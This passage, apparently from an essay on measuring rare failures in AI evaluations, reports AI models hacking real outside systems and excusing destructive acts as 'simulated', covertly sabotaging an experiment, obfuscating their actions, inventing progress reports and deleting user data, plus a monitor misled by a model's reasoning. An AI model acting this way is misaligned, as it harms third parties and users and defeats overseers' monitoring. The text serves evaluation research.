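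Experiments on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, support the later view. Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point this raised the share of replies that acknowledged a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the model was just as likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original plan only when it received an unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet.

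Anthropic also ran several models in a simulated version of the faulty test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These differences mean that the faulty set-up alone did not determine the result. The exact rates are less informative, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly in these tests, that the situation was fake in some way.

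Both explanations of the incidents are correct. The models could not have reached the outside systems without the configuration error, but a more cautious model would probably have done no harm despite it. This was an execution error in Anscombe's terms, though the observations still had value. The error made the tests invalid as measurements of hacking skill and accidentally turned them into tests of whether a model would stop at a boundary. Anthropic had never run such a test deliberately, and its pre-release checks had not revealed the problem.

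A reassuring result can also be the unusual one. In one of the incidents, an internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the original run would have greatly overestimated how often the model stops in that situation.

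Serious failures may also be unusually hard for graders to catch. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the same sensitivity for all failures, so it would undercount those accompanied by reasoning that misleads the grader.

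### Rare behaviour in training and in system cards

Developers also report rare behaviour from much larger samples. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes (0.025%), the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that the environment was simulated. A 60-run test would miss behaviour that rare 98.5% of the time. These episodes came mostly from a group of tasks on simulated computers and websites, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The model's behaviour was real, although a fault in the set-up had again given it the opportunity.

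AI classifiers produced these rates, and Anthropic advises caution about absolute figures from a single classifier. Still, false flags can't outnumber total flags, so a classifier that flags one episode in 4,000 can be wrong about at most one in 4,000. Comparisons are more reliable because the classifier's mistakes partly cancel out. On the tasks where the behaviour was most common, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, and was 0.022% for Mythos 5.1. Differences in training tasks may explain part of the gap between the two models.

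According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of the model actively obfuscated what they were doing in rare cases. Anthropic also admits there to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Deceptive behaviour isn't always that rare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives a deception rate of 1.6% in real use.

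In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in simulated workplaces and measured how often they recurred. In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory had objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 graded the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models never did.

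Peirce's rule rejects the most important of these results as an error. The models averaged one sabotaged run each, with a standard deviation of 3.16. Gemini's count of 11 is therefore 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule's limit for 12 observations is about 1.97. Removing Gemini lowers the overall sabotage rate from 5% of runs to 0.45%. But occasional grading errors are a very poor explanation for sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, and anyone can check the grading because the researchers have published all 240 transcripts.

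A real behaviour isn't necessarily typical. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may suit that model's weaknesses, and other models might fail in a different version. No sabotage in 20 runs is also compatible with a rate of up to about 14% for any one model. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference. If a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, the misbehaviour is real, but the model might act differently in a real laboratory.

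### Failures that no test anticipated

In all these evaluations, someone first decided what to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI looks for failures nobody has predicted. AI graders read real ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those where the user becomes more upset or frustrated. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group similar problems together.

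OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's rules for them in conversations with worsening sentiment. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant, and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without making a backup. A grader who saw only the code might well have passed it, but the failure became obvious when the user ran the macro and reported that all the data had gone. In another conversation, the model repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports.

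A mood change is a useful reason to read a conversation but weak evidence of a failure. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, for example, only about 2% of the selected ones would. The method also misses failures that leave users happy, such as flattery or a convincing false answer, so it can't give an overall failure rate.

OpenAI checked its graders against human experts and found that more capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic, which makes sense for comparing graders. But a larger share of flags will be correct in such a test than in everyday use, for the same reason the million-run grader looked excellent when 8% of runs failed.

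### How many extreme results remain unexplained

No one has published the share of extreme evaluation results that remain unexplained after review. Evaluators differ in which results they examine, and few report the cases they could not settle.

The constitution audit has the most useful partial figure. In the table with 153 flags, the AI reviewers first confirmed 67 violations, rejected 29 and called 57 (37%) borderline. A second round required a yes or no on each borderline case, and 32 were confirmed as violations. The transcripts recorded what the model had done in the borderline cases, and the doubt was mostly about whether that broke the constitution.

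Investigators can also explain what happened without being able to explain why. Anthropic established how the models in the four incidents had reached the internet and what they did there, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. An evaluator can decide whether a failure belongs in the count without knowing why it happened, but a developer who wants to prevent the next one needs to know.

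Evaluators can account for unsettled cases by reporting a range. The 153 flags came from 1,529 transcripts. Counting every borderline case as a pass gives a violation rate of 4.4% across the seven models, and counting every one as a failure gives 8.1%. The final count of 99 violations gives 6.5%, with a 95% sampling interval of roughly 5.3% to 7.8%. Disagreement about what counted as a violation therefore added more uncertainty than the limited number of runs did.
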